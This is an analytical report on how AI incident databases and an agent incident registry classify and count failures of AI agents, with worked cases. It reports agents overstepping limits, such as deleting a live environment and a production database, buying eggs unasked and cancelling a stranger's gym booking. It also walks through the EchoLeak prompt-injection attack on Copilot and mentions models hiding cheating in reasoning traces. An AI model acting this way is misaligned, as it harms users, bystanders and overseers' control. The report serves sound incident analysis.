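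The AIID's developer and deployer fields would both list Amazon. Both entries would be accurate, but they would hide the important distinction among the people who built Kiro, those who managed access to the live system and the engineer who used the agent. The fields are more useful when a customer deploys another company's agent, but they still identify the parties without recording what each did wrong.

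According to the AI Incident Database, MIT's code for the main cause is "AI" if the risk arises from the system's own decisions or actions, and "human" if it arises from human actions such as improper use or a poor choice of training data. "Other" covers ambiguous cases. The Kiro incident could get any of the three codes, and whichever the coder chose, the structured data would not include the rest of the causal chain.

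MIT's separate code for intent is even harder to apply to agents. An outcome counts as intentional if it was an expected result of pursuing a goal, but the definition doesn't specify whose goal. Kiro presumably expected its command to delete the environment, but the engineer presumably didn't expect an outage.

Judging by the published totals, this ambiguity could affect many entries. Of the 988 classified incidents, 416 are intentional, but only 289 have a human or "other" as the main cause, so at least 127 must be coded as both "AI" and "intentional". Some of these may involve systems that people designed to deceive, which is MIT's own example of an intentional risk. A reader would be wrong to assume that all 127 involve AI systems acting on harmful intentions of their own.

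### Known and potential failures

The GMF taxonomy goes further into technical causes and shows how sure its annotators are. Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, designed it for public reports, whose readers seldom know exactly what went wrong inside a system. The annotator works from what is easiest to establish towards what is hardest:

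1. Identify the system's goal, which the reports nearly always reveal.
2. Find earlier incidents in the database that involved the same goal.
3. Use those incidents and expert knowledge to infer which methods the system used.
4. Infer the likely technical failures from the goal, the methods and similar past cases.

In one worked example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook mistranslated his "good morning" post as "attack them". The system's goal was translation, and a news report mentioned that Facebook had moved to neural networks. Earlier translation incidents suggested two likely failures: limited training data and distributional bias, a skew that a system picks up from patterns in its data.

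The annotator links each code to passages in the reports, marks it as "known" or "potential", and writes down the reasoning. A later editor can then see why the annotator blamed the training data, for example, and change the code if better evidence appears. When Pittaras and McGregor had covered about 12 percent of the database, their codes were split almost evenly between known and potential. Anyone counting failure causes should therefore count the two separately.

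The method can also repeat mistakes, because annotators use earlier codes to help choose later ones. A mistaken diagnosis of one translation system could spread to the next, so incidents coded with the same potential cause aren't independent evidence for it.

GMF covered 188 incidents, about a quarter of the database, when Paeth and colleagues wrote in 2024. They point out that it suits some incidents poorly because it classifies technical failings, and people can do harm with an AI system that works as designed. Similarly, in the Kiro case, GMF could record a potential failure in how the agent planned its task, but not the engineer's excessive permissions, which aren't a flaw in an AI technique. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* warns that safety measures aimed only at models could neglect failures of integration and human oversight. A causal taxonomy limited to technical failures could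 miss them too.

GMF's written rationales and certainty marks would still be useful in a record of a causal chain. An editor could list the steps in order, cite a source for each and mark it as known or potential. For Kiro, the editor would mark the broad permissions as known, because Amazon admits to them, and an existing two-person rule as potential until somebody resolved the conflict between the accounts.

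The AI Incident Database's *Submitting Incident Responses* also invites organisations named in an entry to publish a response, which can cover root causes and what they did to prevent a repeat. Amazon's correction is roughly such a response, and filing it beside the press reports would keep both accounts on record, though a company has an obvious interest in blaming a setting rather than its product.

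### Who gets the blame depends on the question

MIT codes AI as the main cause of 699 of 988 incidents, or 71 percent. By contrast, in *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?*, Hadan, Hadi Mogavi and colleagues (2025) analysed 202 AIAAIC privacy and ethics incidents from 2023 and 2024 and held an AI algorithm responsible in only 14, or 7 percent.

Two researchers read the reports and coded causes and responsible entities separately. An incident could have several of each, so the percentages add up to more than 100:

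| Group of causes | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational | 117 | 58% |
| Human, such as deliberate misuse | 69 | 34% |
| AI technical | 25 | 12% |
| Developer's choice of functions | 10 | 5% |
| Governmental | 8 | 4% |
| No information | 15 | 7% |

The most common cause was a lack of informed consent or transparency, in 81 incidents. The parties responsible included developers and their partners (67 incidents), malicious people (51), organisations that adopted AI (38), and government bodies that adopted it (20).

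The gap between 71 and 7 percent comes partly from the samples. Hadan and colleagues chose entries that AIAAIC had labelled as privacy or ethical issues, so consent was bound to come up often, and 78 of the 202 involved fake or non-consensual content. The definitions also differ. MIT's code can identify the system whose output did the harm, while Hadan and colleagues looked for the party that should answer for it. By their definition, the algorithm isn't responsible if a company trains a model on people's photographs without permission.

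These figures are weak evidence about agents, which were rare in 2023 and 2024. The category closest to the Kiro case, a lack of fail-safe measures, has only four incidents. Hadan and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't trace decisions inside companies from public reports. "Organisational" therefore means an organisation's conduct looked like a cause from outside, and the reports may not show who approved what.

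Their figures on disclosure help explain why. Victims and the general public disclosed 76 of the incidents, the media 49, legal authorities 46 and researchers 22. AI developers and adopting organisations, which have the best records of what happened, disclosed only six and four. Some of the 2026 agent cases break this pattern, since Anthropic itself disclosed the three breaches that its models had caused during tests. But a developer that is first to disclose an incident also gets to give the first explanation of its cause.

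### The records that would test a cause

Ezell and colleagues adapt an approach from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where analysts trace a chain from an organisation's practices to an individual's error. For agents, they group the factors into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, and contextual factors come from the task and surroundings. Both can lead to cognitive errors, which are closest to the harm. "Cognitive" refers to visible flaws in an agent's behaviour and doesn't assume that agents think like people.

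For each group, the table lists the records an investigator would need and a question that the published accounts of the Kiro outage do not answer. "Scaffolding" is the code that passes information between a model, its user and its tools.

| Factors | What they cover | Useful records | Open question about Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt, scaffolding | System prompts, scaffolding logs, technical documentation, change logs | Did the scaffolding require confirmation before a deletion? |
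| Contextual | Task, tools, available information | User prompts, text the agent retrieved, tool permissions, error messages | What did the engineer ask Kiro to do? |
| Cognitive | Observation, understanding, decision-making, execution | Reasoning traces, responses and actions | Did Kiro register that the environment was live? |

The four cognitive steps are more precise than a label such as "lack of capability or robustness". Ezell and colleagues illustrate them with an agent that adds payments to a website. It might overlook existing code, fail to understand that subscriptions need repeat billing, choose an insecure card form, or choose the right form but write it without error handling. Each mistake needs a different fix, but a news report might say only that a coding agent broke the checkout.

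The framework covers the deploying organisation less well. It lists excessive tool access as a contextual factor, which fits Kiro's permissions, but has no separate category for managers' decisions to let an agent inherit those permissions. The aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues cite has levels for supervision and organisational influences. An agent framework could borrow these, since Amazon's main remedies concerned access and review.

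EchoLeak, an attack in which a malicious email made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, shows the limits of public information. Ezell and colleagues could identify a likely factor in each group: Copilot's scaffolding failed to filter the malicious input or block the harmful output, the attacker's text was in an inbox that Copilot could read, and the model followed the hidden instructions.

The available evidence doesn't establish why Copilot followed the attacker's instructions. Copilot may have mistaken the attacker's text for a user's request, or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. The first explanation suggests that Microsoft should separate trusted instructions from retrieved text more clearly, while the second suggests a problem in the model's training. Deciding between these explanations would require the activity logs and the model's reasoning traces. An outsider would also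 need documentation of Microsoft's defences and its patch to judge whether the fix addressed the cause or only blocked that particular attack.

Even full logs might not show what caused an incident. A reasoning trace can reveal a false assumption or a plan to cheat, but it doesn't always match the process that produced the action. Ezell and colleagues also cite evidence that training a model not to write about cheating can teach it to hide the behaviour. Investigators should therefore check a trace against what the agent did before relying on it.

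### Privacy, trade secrets and storage

There are good reasons not to publish all these records. An agent's logs can contain its user's messages, browsing history and account details. Scaffolding code and model internals are commercially valuable, and details of a security flaw could help attackers. Companies may also avoid writing down causes if they don't know how a court would use the document.

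Ezell and colleagues propose two levels of access. An ordinary incident report would include redacted logs, the exact model version and a description of the agent's tools. The developer would keep fuller records, including how the agent obtained its access, and show them to investigators on request. For severe incidents, investigators might also need secure access to the model itself to reconstruct what happened.

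This compromise seems reasonable, but it works only if the logs still exist. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange to have nothing stored. OpenAI may have taken as long as 54 days to find the Medicare breach. With a similar delay in a commercial product, a 30-day log could be deleted before anyone found the incident.

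Keeping all agent logs for years would be expensive and would create a large store of private data that someone could steal. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when harm is more likely or could be more severe, for example when an agent can make purchases from a user's account. By that logic, logs should also be kept longer when an agent has permission to delete a live system.

### What EU rules require

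The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to document serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act counts an incident as serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
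- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives more detail on what to report. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Ezell and colleagues noted, based on its third draft, that the EU hadn't explained how to conduct a root cause analysis. Under the final Code, companies report the chain of events and a root cause analysis, including the model's outputs, the inputs that contributed to them, and any safeguards that failed or were circumvented. The method is still largely left to the company.

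The Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in hiring and credit scoring. The latest dates for a first report are similar:

| Type of incident | Code of Practice | High-risk systems under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate deadline |
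| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 for a widespread infringement |

Under the Code, the reporting deadline is counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, so slow detection alone doesn't make a report late. Signatories then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They keep the incident documentation for at least five years, though not necessarily every raw log.

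For high-risk systems, the provider must also investigate the incident, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. That rule would be valuable for agents, because a quick patch can remove the behaviour that investigators need to reproduce. But a 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Most of these reports will probably have to wait until then.

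Neither the Act nor the Code requires companies to publish their incident reports, and the Act obliges authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. A regulator could therefore have a detailed account of what caused an incident while the AIID's editors had only a press release and a news story. The Kiro outage probably wouldn't have led to even a confidential report, because losing a spending dashboard for 13 hours is neither irreversible nor obviously a serious harm.

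## What the agent entries show

Neither the AIID nor AIAAIC has fields for recording how an agent and the people around it interacted before an incident, so Wang and colleagues coded their 695 cases from scratch using the underlying news reports.

### Twelve kinds of failure

Wang and colleagues organised the cases by when a person runs into trouble with an agent: while it is working, once something has gone wrong, or over a long period of use. These stages come from guidelines for human-AI interaction that Saleema Amershi and colleagues published in 2019. The guidelines also have a stage for first contact, which Wang and colleagues merged into the first of these three because questions such as what the system can do keep coming up until the task is over.

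Two researchers developed the categories within each stage from 200 randomly selected incidents. They wrote a short description of what had gone wrong in each, without a prepared list to choose from (a method called open coding). They then grouped similar descriptions, discussed the groups with the rest of the team, changed the definitions and coded the 200 incidents again, repeating this for more than sixteen rounds. They split one category in two, for example, to separate cases where people saw the problem but had no time to act from cases where people tried to stop the agent and failed.

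The resulting list has 12 failure modes. An incident can have more than one, and the published counts add up to 1,142, or about 1.6 per incident.

The table shows the seven modes most related to delay and control. The percentages are calculated from the published counts, out of 242 high-autonomy and 453 low-autonomy cases.

| Failure mode | High-autonomy cases | Share of all high-autonomy cases | Share of all low-autonomy cases | Kappa |
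|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited visibility: the user can't tell what the agent is doing or has done | 19 of 38 | 8% | 4% | 0.85 |
| Insufficient control: the user can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 36 of 81 | 15% | 10% | 0.85 |
| Boundary violation: it does more than the user understood they had delegated | 91 of 261 | 38% | 38% | 0.89 |
| Failure goes undetected: nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people | 38 of 152 | 16% | 25% | 0.80 |
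| No timely intervention: the failure is visible, but too late to stop | 54 of 60 | 22% | 1% | 0.91 |
| Intervention or handoff failure: an attempt to stop it or hand over to a person fails | 17 of 42 | 7% | 6% | 0.91 |
| No effective repair: those affected can't undo or remedy the result | 20 of 42 | 8% | 5% | 0.79 |

Of the 12 modes, the two researchers agreed least on behaviour that drifts over time and most on confusion about the agent's role. Agreement was good for every mode, but the figures for rare modes are based on very few cases. Only 42 of the 695 incidents involve "no effective repair", so the 139 incidents that both researchers coded probably included about eight of them. One or two more disagreements would have noticeably changed the kappa for that mode.

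Percentages within each band are more informative than the raw counts because the collection has almost twice as many low-autonomy cases as high-autonomy ones. Boundary violations make up the same share of both bands, even though only 91 of the 261 are high autonomy.

Agents' errors differ in form from those of tools that only generate content. When an Asian student asked Playground AI, an image tool, to make her headshot look more professional, it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes, but she could discard the result. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card.

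Wang and colleagues found all 12 failure modes in both autonomy bands and conclude that more autonomy changes the form of a failure more often than its category. That result is partly due to how they built the categories, because nearly two-thirds of the cases were low autonomy and the team revised the definitions until they covered every case. They acknowledge that a collection weighted towards autonomous agents might have produced different categories.

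They also argue that the form of a failure depends critically on the agent's setup, not only on the underlying model. For example, if Operator had only been able to report prices, it would have given the journalist a list. The argument is plausible, but the 695 cases can't establish it, because they involve different products doing different tasks between 2016 and 2026, and most of the high-autonomy cases come from the later years. A proper test would give one model the same task under several setups, as Wang and colleagues recommend.

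### Why fewer "undetected" failures doesn't mean faster detection

Undetected failures appear in about 16 percent of the high-autonomy cases and 25 percent of the low-autonomy ones. These figures can't show whether people notice agents' mistakes sooner than chatbots' mistakes.

Someone has to notice a failure before it can enter a database, and some failures are much easier for outsiders to find. Deloitte, for example, delivered an A$440,000 report to the Australian government with invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm spotted them because the report was public. If an agent makes a similar error in a company's internal records, no outside reader will see it.

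Adding just 31 undetected high-autonomy failures to the collection, and no low-autonomy cases, would remove the difference by bringing both shares to about 25 percent. The researchers' searches probably missed more than 200 published cases of all kinds, and nobody knows how many failures went unpublished.

The code applies if an error affected later actions or people before anyone noticed it, whether that took a minute or a year, so it doesn't measure delay either.

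The code "no timely intervention" describes a similar problem. It applies when people see the failure but can't prevent its immediate effect, so they are hardly better off than if they had missed it. Counting both codes together reverses the comparison, with up to 38 percent of high-autonomy cases and up to 26 percent of low-autonomy ones. The actual shares may be lower because an incident can have both codes.

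The most lopsided figure in the table, 54 of 60 for "no timely intervention", follows partly from the definitions. A case counts as high autonomy if, among other things, the user only observes what the agent has done, and such a user will often be too late to stop it. Wang and colleagues think the pattern fits their explanation of how autonomy matters, but they draw no inferences from differences between their counts.

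### A database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026, a Cursor agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a company whose software handles reservations and payments for car rental firms. The agent was working on a test version of the software and had access to a digital key for Railway, the service that held PocketOS's data. Someone had issued the key for managing web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete live data.

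The fields of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* record the date as 24 April. They list Cursor, its maker Anysphere, and Anthropic, whose Claude model ran the agent, as the alleged developers. They list PocketOS and its founder, Jer Crane, as the deployers, and PocketOS, its customers and car rental businesses as the harmed parties. The entry also has the label "AI agent systems" and the same four MIT codes as the Replit deletion.

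Much of the case's useful detail appears only in the prose. The nine seconds are mentioned in the titles of the news reports, and the description covers the key's excessive permissions and Railway's help in recovering the data. Railway's products are listed under implicated systems, but the company isn't listed as a developer, although the key's hidden permissions arguably contributed as much to the incident as the agent did.

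AIM's entry has similar gaps. According to its summary, the deletion caused a 30-hour outage, but no field records the outage's length. The OECD's software also lists real estate as one of the industries, probably because it classified "rental management platform" as a service for landlords, so anyone counting agent incidents in real estate would include this car rental case.

### Lovable's faulty access checks

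Wang and colleagues say that Lovable's faulty access check shipped unnoticed in more than 170 apps. They seem to have merged two separate discoveries, and the faulty check is known to have appeared in only one app.

In February 2026, Taimur Khan, a technology entrepreneur, found a faulty access check in an education app that Lovable had featured on its own site. The check turned away logged-in users and gave anonymous visitors full access. According to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*, the app exposed 18,697 user records. Khan reported the problem through Lovable's support channel, and Lovable closed his ticket without responding.

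The figure of 170 comes from a scan almost a year earlier. Albergotti (2025), in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck*, reports that two employees of Replit, a competitor, checked 1,645 apps featured on Lovable's site. In 170 of them, anyone could read users' information, such as names, email addresses and financial details. The first case they looked into came from incorrect settings in a database from another company, Supabase. TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps* reports that Khan cited the scan as a sign that mistakes like the one he had found might be common, which may be how the two findings were combined.

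The correction changes how far one error is known to have spread, but not Wang and colleagues' totals, because the case counts once either way.

The scan is still a good example of a slow case, and its dates are unusually well documented:

- On 20 March 2025, Matt Palmer of Replit noticed the first exposed site and alerted Lovable's chief executive. Palmer said Lovable told him there was no issue.
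- On 21 March, he and a colleague found the 170 vulnerable apps.
- On 14 April, another engineer wrote that he had extracted home addresses and personal debt amounts from several Lovable sites in 47 minutes.
- On 29 May, the flaw appeared in the US National Vulnerability Database.

Seventy days therefore passed between Palmer's first warning and the public record. This measures how long the problem remained unpublished after an outsider had found it. The time to detection can't be calculated from the published account, which doesn't give the dates when the 170 apps went online.

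The security record of the flaw, GCVE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), has a field, missing from the AI incident databases, that shows Lovable's platform was affected up to 15 April 2025. According to a note, Lovable disputes the record because each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own app's data. If Lovable is right, this would be a case of people using an AI tool carelessly. But Lovable had told customers that apps built with its service were "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", so it can't easily put all the responsibility on them.

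AIM has an entry on another Lovable flaw, OECD's *Lovable AI App Builder Exposes Sensitive User Data via API Flaw* (2026). A researcher reported the flaw on 3 March 2026 and made it public 48 days later, when it was still unfixed. AIM's entry gives the date he made it public, 20 April, and its summary doesn't mention the 48-day gap.

The PocketOS entry and a broader one from May, OECD's *AI-Coded Apps Leak Sensitive Data Due to Poor Security* (2026), both list businesses and consumers as the affected stakeholders, reputational damage as a harm, IT hosting as an industry and content generation as the system's task. The other harm listed is economic for PocketOS and a violation of rights for the leaky apps. The fields don't show that the PocketOS event was over in seconds, while the kind of exposure caused by leaky apps can last for months.

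### A stranger on a gym waitlist

An agent can harm someone who has no connection to it. Andrew Bird, an Australian, had an OpenClaw agent running on Claude book popular gym classes for him. The agent found that it could book classes weeks earlier than the gym allowed. When Bird was fourth on the waitlist for another class, he asked whether the agent could move him to the top, according to Schneier in *AI Genie in the Wild*. It replied that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and that it had tested this by removing the person in first place, whom it couldn't put back.

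Accounts differ on what Bird asked for, and the difference affects the incident's coding. In Schneier's version he asked whether he could be moved up, but in Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) he asked the agent to move him up. If he only asked a question, the agent turned a request for information into an action by canceling a stranger's place, much as Operator did with the eggs. If he asked to be moved up, the agent followed his instruction in an unacceptable way.

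The AI Incident Database's entry for *Incident 1642* records who was harmed. The first harmed party listed is "Gym member removed from waitlist by Andrew Bird's AI agent". The same field also lists gym members in general, users of online booking systems, users of agents and users of OpenClaw. A program that counted these names would find five harmed parties, although the description mentions one person who lost a place. No field marks that person as a bystander, and the agent's failure to undo the cancellation appears only in the description. A copy of the entry from early September has no taxonomy codes.

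The gap before publication is again a poor substitute for time to detection. The AIID dates the incident to 30 April, and the OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026) is dated 10 August, 102 days later. Bird knew what had happened as soon as the agent told him, though the person who lost the place may not have known why.

Wang and colleagues use this case, AIID incident 1642, to illustrate harm that nobody could repair. It can't have been in the AIID data they copied on 17 June, because the database's numbering had only reached 1618 by the end of July. They must have added at least this example later, and they don't say whether the 695 cases include it.

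### Whether agent incidents are increasing

More agent entries could mean that agents fail more often, but there are several other possible explanations. Roughly speaking, the number of entries a researcher finds is the product of four things:

entries = uses of agents × failures per use × share of failures published × share of published cases found

The number of recorded agent incidents could quadruple even if agents failed at the same rate per use. This would happen if people used agents twice as much as a year ago, journalists reported a 50% larger share of failures, and better tagging helped researchers find a third more of the published cases (2 × 1.5 × 1.33).

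AIM offers a partial check on how press attention affects incident counts, though only for AI in general. At a conference in January, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of AI incidents in the news was rising but that their share of all the AI-related events it detected had stayed stable. This suggests that much of the increase reflects more news about AI. It doesn't show that AI systems are failing at a constant rate, because the OECD divided by news events and not by how much people used AI. If news about product launches and investments grew faster than AI use, the share could stay stable even while the failure rate rose.

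Duplicates would also distort any trend in agent incidents based on AIM, since the repeated entries on the Hugging Face attack could create a spike in a monthly chart.

An older page of results from MIT's tracker has no category for agents, but its figures show how other kinds of incident can distort a trend. Malicious actors account for 35 percent of the incidents in the full dataset but 57 percent of those reported in 2025, mostly because of fraud and scams. When fraud grows that quickly, agent accidents can become a smaller share of the total even while their number rises.

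The AIID's editors noted a cluster of agent cases between February and April 2026, which is the closest thing to a reported trend in such cases. But their roundups group incidents by the date editors added them rather than the date they happened.

Inconsistent tagging adds more uncertainty. The PocketOS entry is labeled "AI agent systems" and the gym entry "AI agent system", in the singular, so an exact search for either label would miss one of them. Researchers who want to measure a trend should therefore apply one definition to both old and new entries.

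The chance that a failure becomes public is the hardest of the four to estimate. Wang and colleagues expect public databases to over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language journalism, and to miss failures that organisations catch internally. The cases above also became public through people who had a reason to disclose them. PocketOS's founder posted about the deletion to warn others, Bird wrote about his own agent, and Lovable's exposed apps became known because a competitor's employees searched for them.

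Kumar and colleagues' agent registry has the same limit, since public disclosures don't show how many agents were running without trouble. The Lovable scan is a rare exception because it also counted the apps without the flaw. The Replit employees checked 1,645 apps and found 170 exposed, or about 10 percent. Lovable had chosen to feature those apps, so the figure may not apply to all its customers, and it is a rate per finished app rather than per task. Repeating the scan each year on a new set of featured apps would still show whether the flaw was becoming more common. An incident database can't show this because it doesn't record the apps without the flaw.

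## What a registry built for agents adds

Researchers who study agents through the AIID or AIAAIC have to find the relevant cases and code most of the details themselves. The Agent Incident Registry (AIR) is meant to spare them both tasks. It includes only events that involve agents, and every entry has fields for how the event came about, including what triggered it, who or what acted, and whether a safeguard worked. Its website describes it as "CVE for agent incidents", after the numbering scheme for software flaws. The Replit deletion is AIR-2025-0061, and the curators will never reuse that number.

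Kumar and colleagues analysed the 487 entries that the registry held on 5 September 2026, all about events that became public in 2022 or later.

### How an event gets in

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, academic demonstrations, news stories and court records, and found 602 candidates. They looked for duplicates by comparing identifiers, sources, quotations, vendors, dates and titles, and a curator checked every suggested match. Merging duplicates removed 115, leaving the 487 entries.

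Each entry needs at least one source that someone has retrieved and a word-for-word quotation from it that supports the account of the event. The registry quarantines leads without a retrievable source and excludes them from its statistics. In September there were 52 such leads. The sourcing rule keeps out hearsay, but a quotation proves only that a source made a claim. In 30 entries the quotation comes from a secondary report because the original source was unavailable.

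The counting rules resemble the AIID's. Several reports of one event share an entry, and so do all the victims and malicious files in one campaign. A software flaw and a later attack that exploits it get separate entries only if the attack has its own source and raises its own question of harm. Under these rules, the attack on Hugging Face would probably be one entry, compared with at least ten in AIM. The drawback is that an entry with one victim counts as much as one with ten thousand.

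AIR leaves out deepfakes, disputes over training data, audits of biased output, and most tricks that only get a chatbot to write something forbidden. But it includes flaws that researchers found in a product before anyone exploited them, which the AIID would normally file as issues. Wang and colleagues excluded cases in which an agent caused no failure or harm, so their 695 cases can't be used to check AIR's 487 entries.

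### Role, disclosure class and outcome

Every entry has a causal role, which records what part the AI played:

- agent acted (380 entries): the system itself took the consequential step, even if that step was only fetching a file that nobody had asked for;
- AI as target (69): someone attacked or exposed the AI system;
- human acted on output (36): a person relied on what the AI produced and took the step themselves;
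- elicitation only (2): the source reports a response that someone drew out of the system, and nothing more.

A separate field, the disclosure class, records how the event became known. The table shows how many entries in each of the four classes involved realised harm, meaning that a real party suffered a consequence.

| Disclosure class | What it covers | Entries | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|
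| In the wild | An attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Safety failure | An event that no attacker triggered | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Responsible disclosure | A flaw in a released product that someone reported | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | A failure that researchers produced themselves | 86 | 3 (3%) |

"Safety failure" fits awkwardly among these classes, since it describes the absence of an attacker and not a route to publication.

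AIR codes a break-in to a live product as demonstrated if someone did it only to show that the attack works and the test affected no real party. It therefore codes EchoLeak as demonstrated, although a paper about the attack calls it a "real-world exploit". The disclosure class alone doesn't determine the coding. For example, AIR counts one research demonstration as realised harm because attack code ran on the machines of 16 users who had not consented.

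Kumar and colleagues handle missing information differently for harm than for other facts. If a source doesn't mention safeguards, they code them as unknown, but if it doesn't mention a victim, they code the harm as unrealised. Nobody documented customer harm from EchoLeak, but some may still have occurred, so the counts of realised harm may be slightly too low.

### What the 24 percent measures

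For their main result, Kumar and colleagues used only the 336 registry entries in which a generative AI system itself acted. Harm occurred in 81 of them, or 24 percent.

The share of entries that involved realised harm, 24 percent, depends mostly on who publishes, so it shouldn't be read as the chance that an agent failure hurts somebody. Of the 336 entries, 242 are responsible disclosures or research demonstrations, and only three of those involved realised harm, compared with 78 of the other 94, which are safety failures or events in the wild. If researchers had published another 242 harmless flaws, the share would have dropped to 14 percent without any change in how often agents hurt people.

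Embrace The Red, a security blog, supplied 75 of the 336 entries. Its *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts from a month-long series in August 2025, on products that include ChatGPT, Cursor and Amazon's Kiro. None of the 75 entries involved realised harm, and removing them raises the share of entries with realised harm to 31 percent. Without the ten largest sources, the share is 40 percent.

Kumar and colleagues calculated the uncertainty in two ways. A standard 95 percent interval, which treats the entries as independent, runs from 20 to 29 percent. They also resampled whole websites, because entries from the same site tend to resemble each other, and this widened the range to between 15 and 38 percent. Both ranges describe only this collection.

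The share of entries involving realised harm also depends on how an agent is defined. Adding 44 entries on physical systems that act on their own but don't use generative AI raises the share to 33 percent, because 43 of them involved realised harm.

### Does more autonomy mean more harm?

Kumar and colleagues also split the 336 entries by the highest level of independent action in the event. Each cell shows the number of entries that involved realised harm, out of the cell's total.

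| Disclosure class | Assistant | Approval-gated copilot | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 24 of 35 | 17 of 17 |
| Safety failure | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 16 of 17 | 13 of 16 |
| Responsible disclosure | 1 of 57 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 74 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 19 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 43 | 1 of 6 |
| All entries | 7 of 83 (8%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 40 of 169 (24%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

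The rise in realised harm across the bottom row mostly comes from which kinds of event people reported at each level of autonomy, so it doesn't show that harm becomes much more likely as people step back. Safety failures and events in the wild make up 8 percent of the assistant entries, 8 percent of the approval-gated ones, 31 percent of the semi-autonomous ones and 56 percent of the fully autonomous ones. Those figures are close to the shares of realised harm.

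Within a single class, the pattern is much weaker. Nearly all safety failures involved realised harm at every level of autonomy, and fully autonomous systems had the lowest share, at 13 of 16. Among events in the wild, fully autonomous systems had the higher share, with harm in all 17 cases compared with 24 of 35 for semi-autonomous systems. That difference could be real, but there are few cases, some may belong to related campaigns, and a failed attack by a fully autonomous system may be less likely to make the news.

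A method called direct standardisation shows how much of the rise is left once every autonomy level has the same mix of classes:

standardised share = Σ (*w* × *r*)

For each class, *w* is its share of all 336 entries, and *r* is the share of its entries at a given autonomy level that involved realised harm. For semi-autonomous systems, no disclosures or demonstrations involved realised harm, so only two terms remain: (56/336 × 24/35) + (38/336 × 16/17), or about 22 percent. The same calculation gives 23 percent for assistants, 28 percent for approval-gated copilots and 32 percent for fully autonomous systems. For all 487 entries, Kumar and colleagues report 42, 41, 34 and 45 percent, from the least autonomous level to the most. The steep climb disappears in both sets of figures, though the 28 percent for approval-gated copilots depends on two entries.

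This doesn't show that autonomy is harmless either. If fully autonomous agents caused more accidents, those accidents would enter the registry as safety failures and change the mix of classes, which standardisation removes. So Kumar and colleagues say that comparing entries within a class is not a causal adjustment. Measuring the effect of autonomy would take counts of how many agents run at each level, or a controlled experiment of the kind Wang and colleagues recommend, and an incident registry has neither.

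### What required fields can't fix

Kumar and colleagues argue that the general databases don't consistently require the facts that matter most for agents. They rate AIM's coverage of how agents fail as "not explicit". That is now a little harsh, because at least some newer AIM entries have an autonomy field, though those on the Replit and PocketOS deletions don't. The OECD codes one entry dated 30 October 2026, about AI-generated abuse images, as "low-action autonomy".

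The information for a required field is often unavailable, however. The performance of safeguards is unreported in 80 percent of entries, and access to tools is unknown in all of them. AIR therefore can't be used to determine whether approval steps or tighter permissions prevent harm, which is probably what a company deploying an agent would most like to know.

An explicit "unknown" is better than a blank because it records that the curator checked the source and didn't find the information. A blank could mean that no one checked.

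Other facts are available but open to interpretation. Kumar and colleagues marked the causal role as debatable in 113 entries, nearly a quarter of the registry. Among the 380 entries coded as "agent acted", they found that 33 percent involved realised harm. Excluding the debatable cases lowers that share to 32 percent, and reassigning them all to minimise or maximise it gives 27 or 42 percent. This uncertainty is considerable, but about as large as the effect of leaving out a few prolific websites.

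None of the fields that Kumar and colleagues describe records time to detection. They cover the system, the course of the event, the safeguards and remedies, and the source. Entries have disclosure dates, but an entry on the Medicare breach would show only that the news came out in September, not that OpenAI had found the breach by 12 August. The Agent Incident Registry's public *Submit an incident* page has no field for detection time either, only fields for a link to a source, a description of up to 2,000 characters, an email address and a name for the credit. A question about who noticed the problem, and when, would be easy to add.

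AIR comes closer to recording a causal chain. Its curators map entries to ten mechanisms from OWASP, a software security organisation, such as "goal hijack", where an attacker redirects the agent, and "identity and privilege abuse". Of the 451 entries that fall within OWASP's scope, 350 have more than one mechanism. The Kiro outage would probably get the code for misusing a legitimate tool and the privilege code, which covers inherited permissions. These codes are more informative than "AI" or "human". But AIR lists the dominant mechanism first rather than the earliest, so the codes wouldn't show that the permissions came before the agent's decision.

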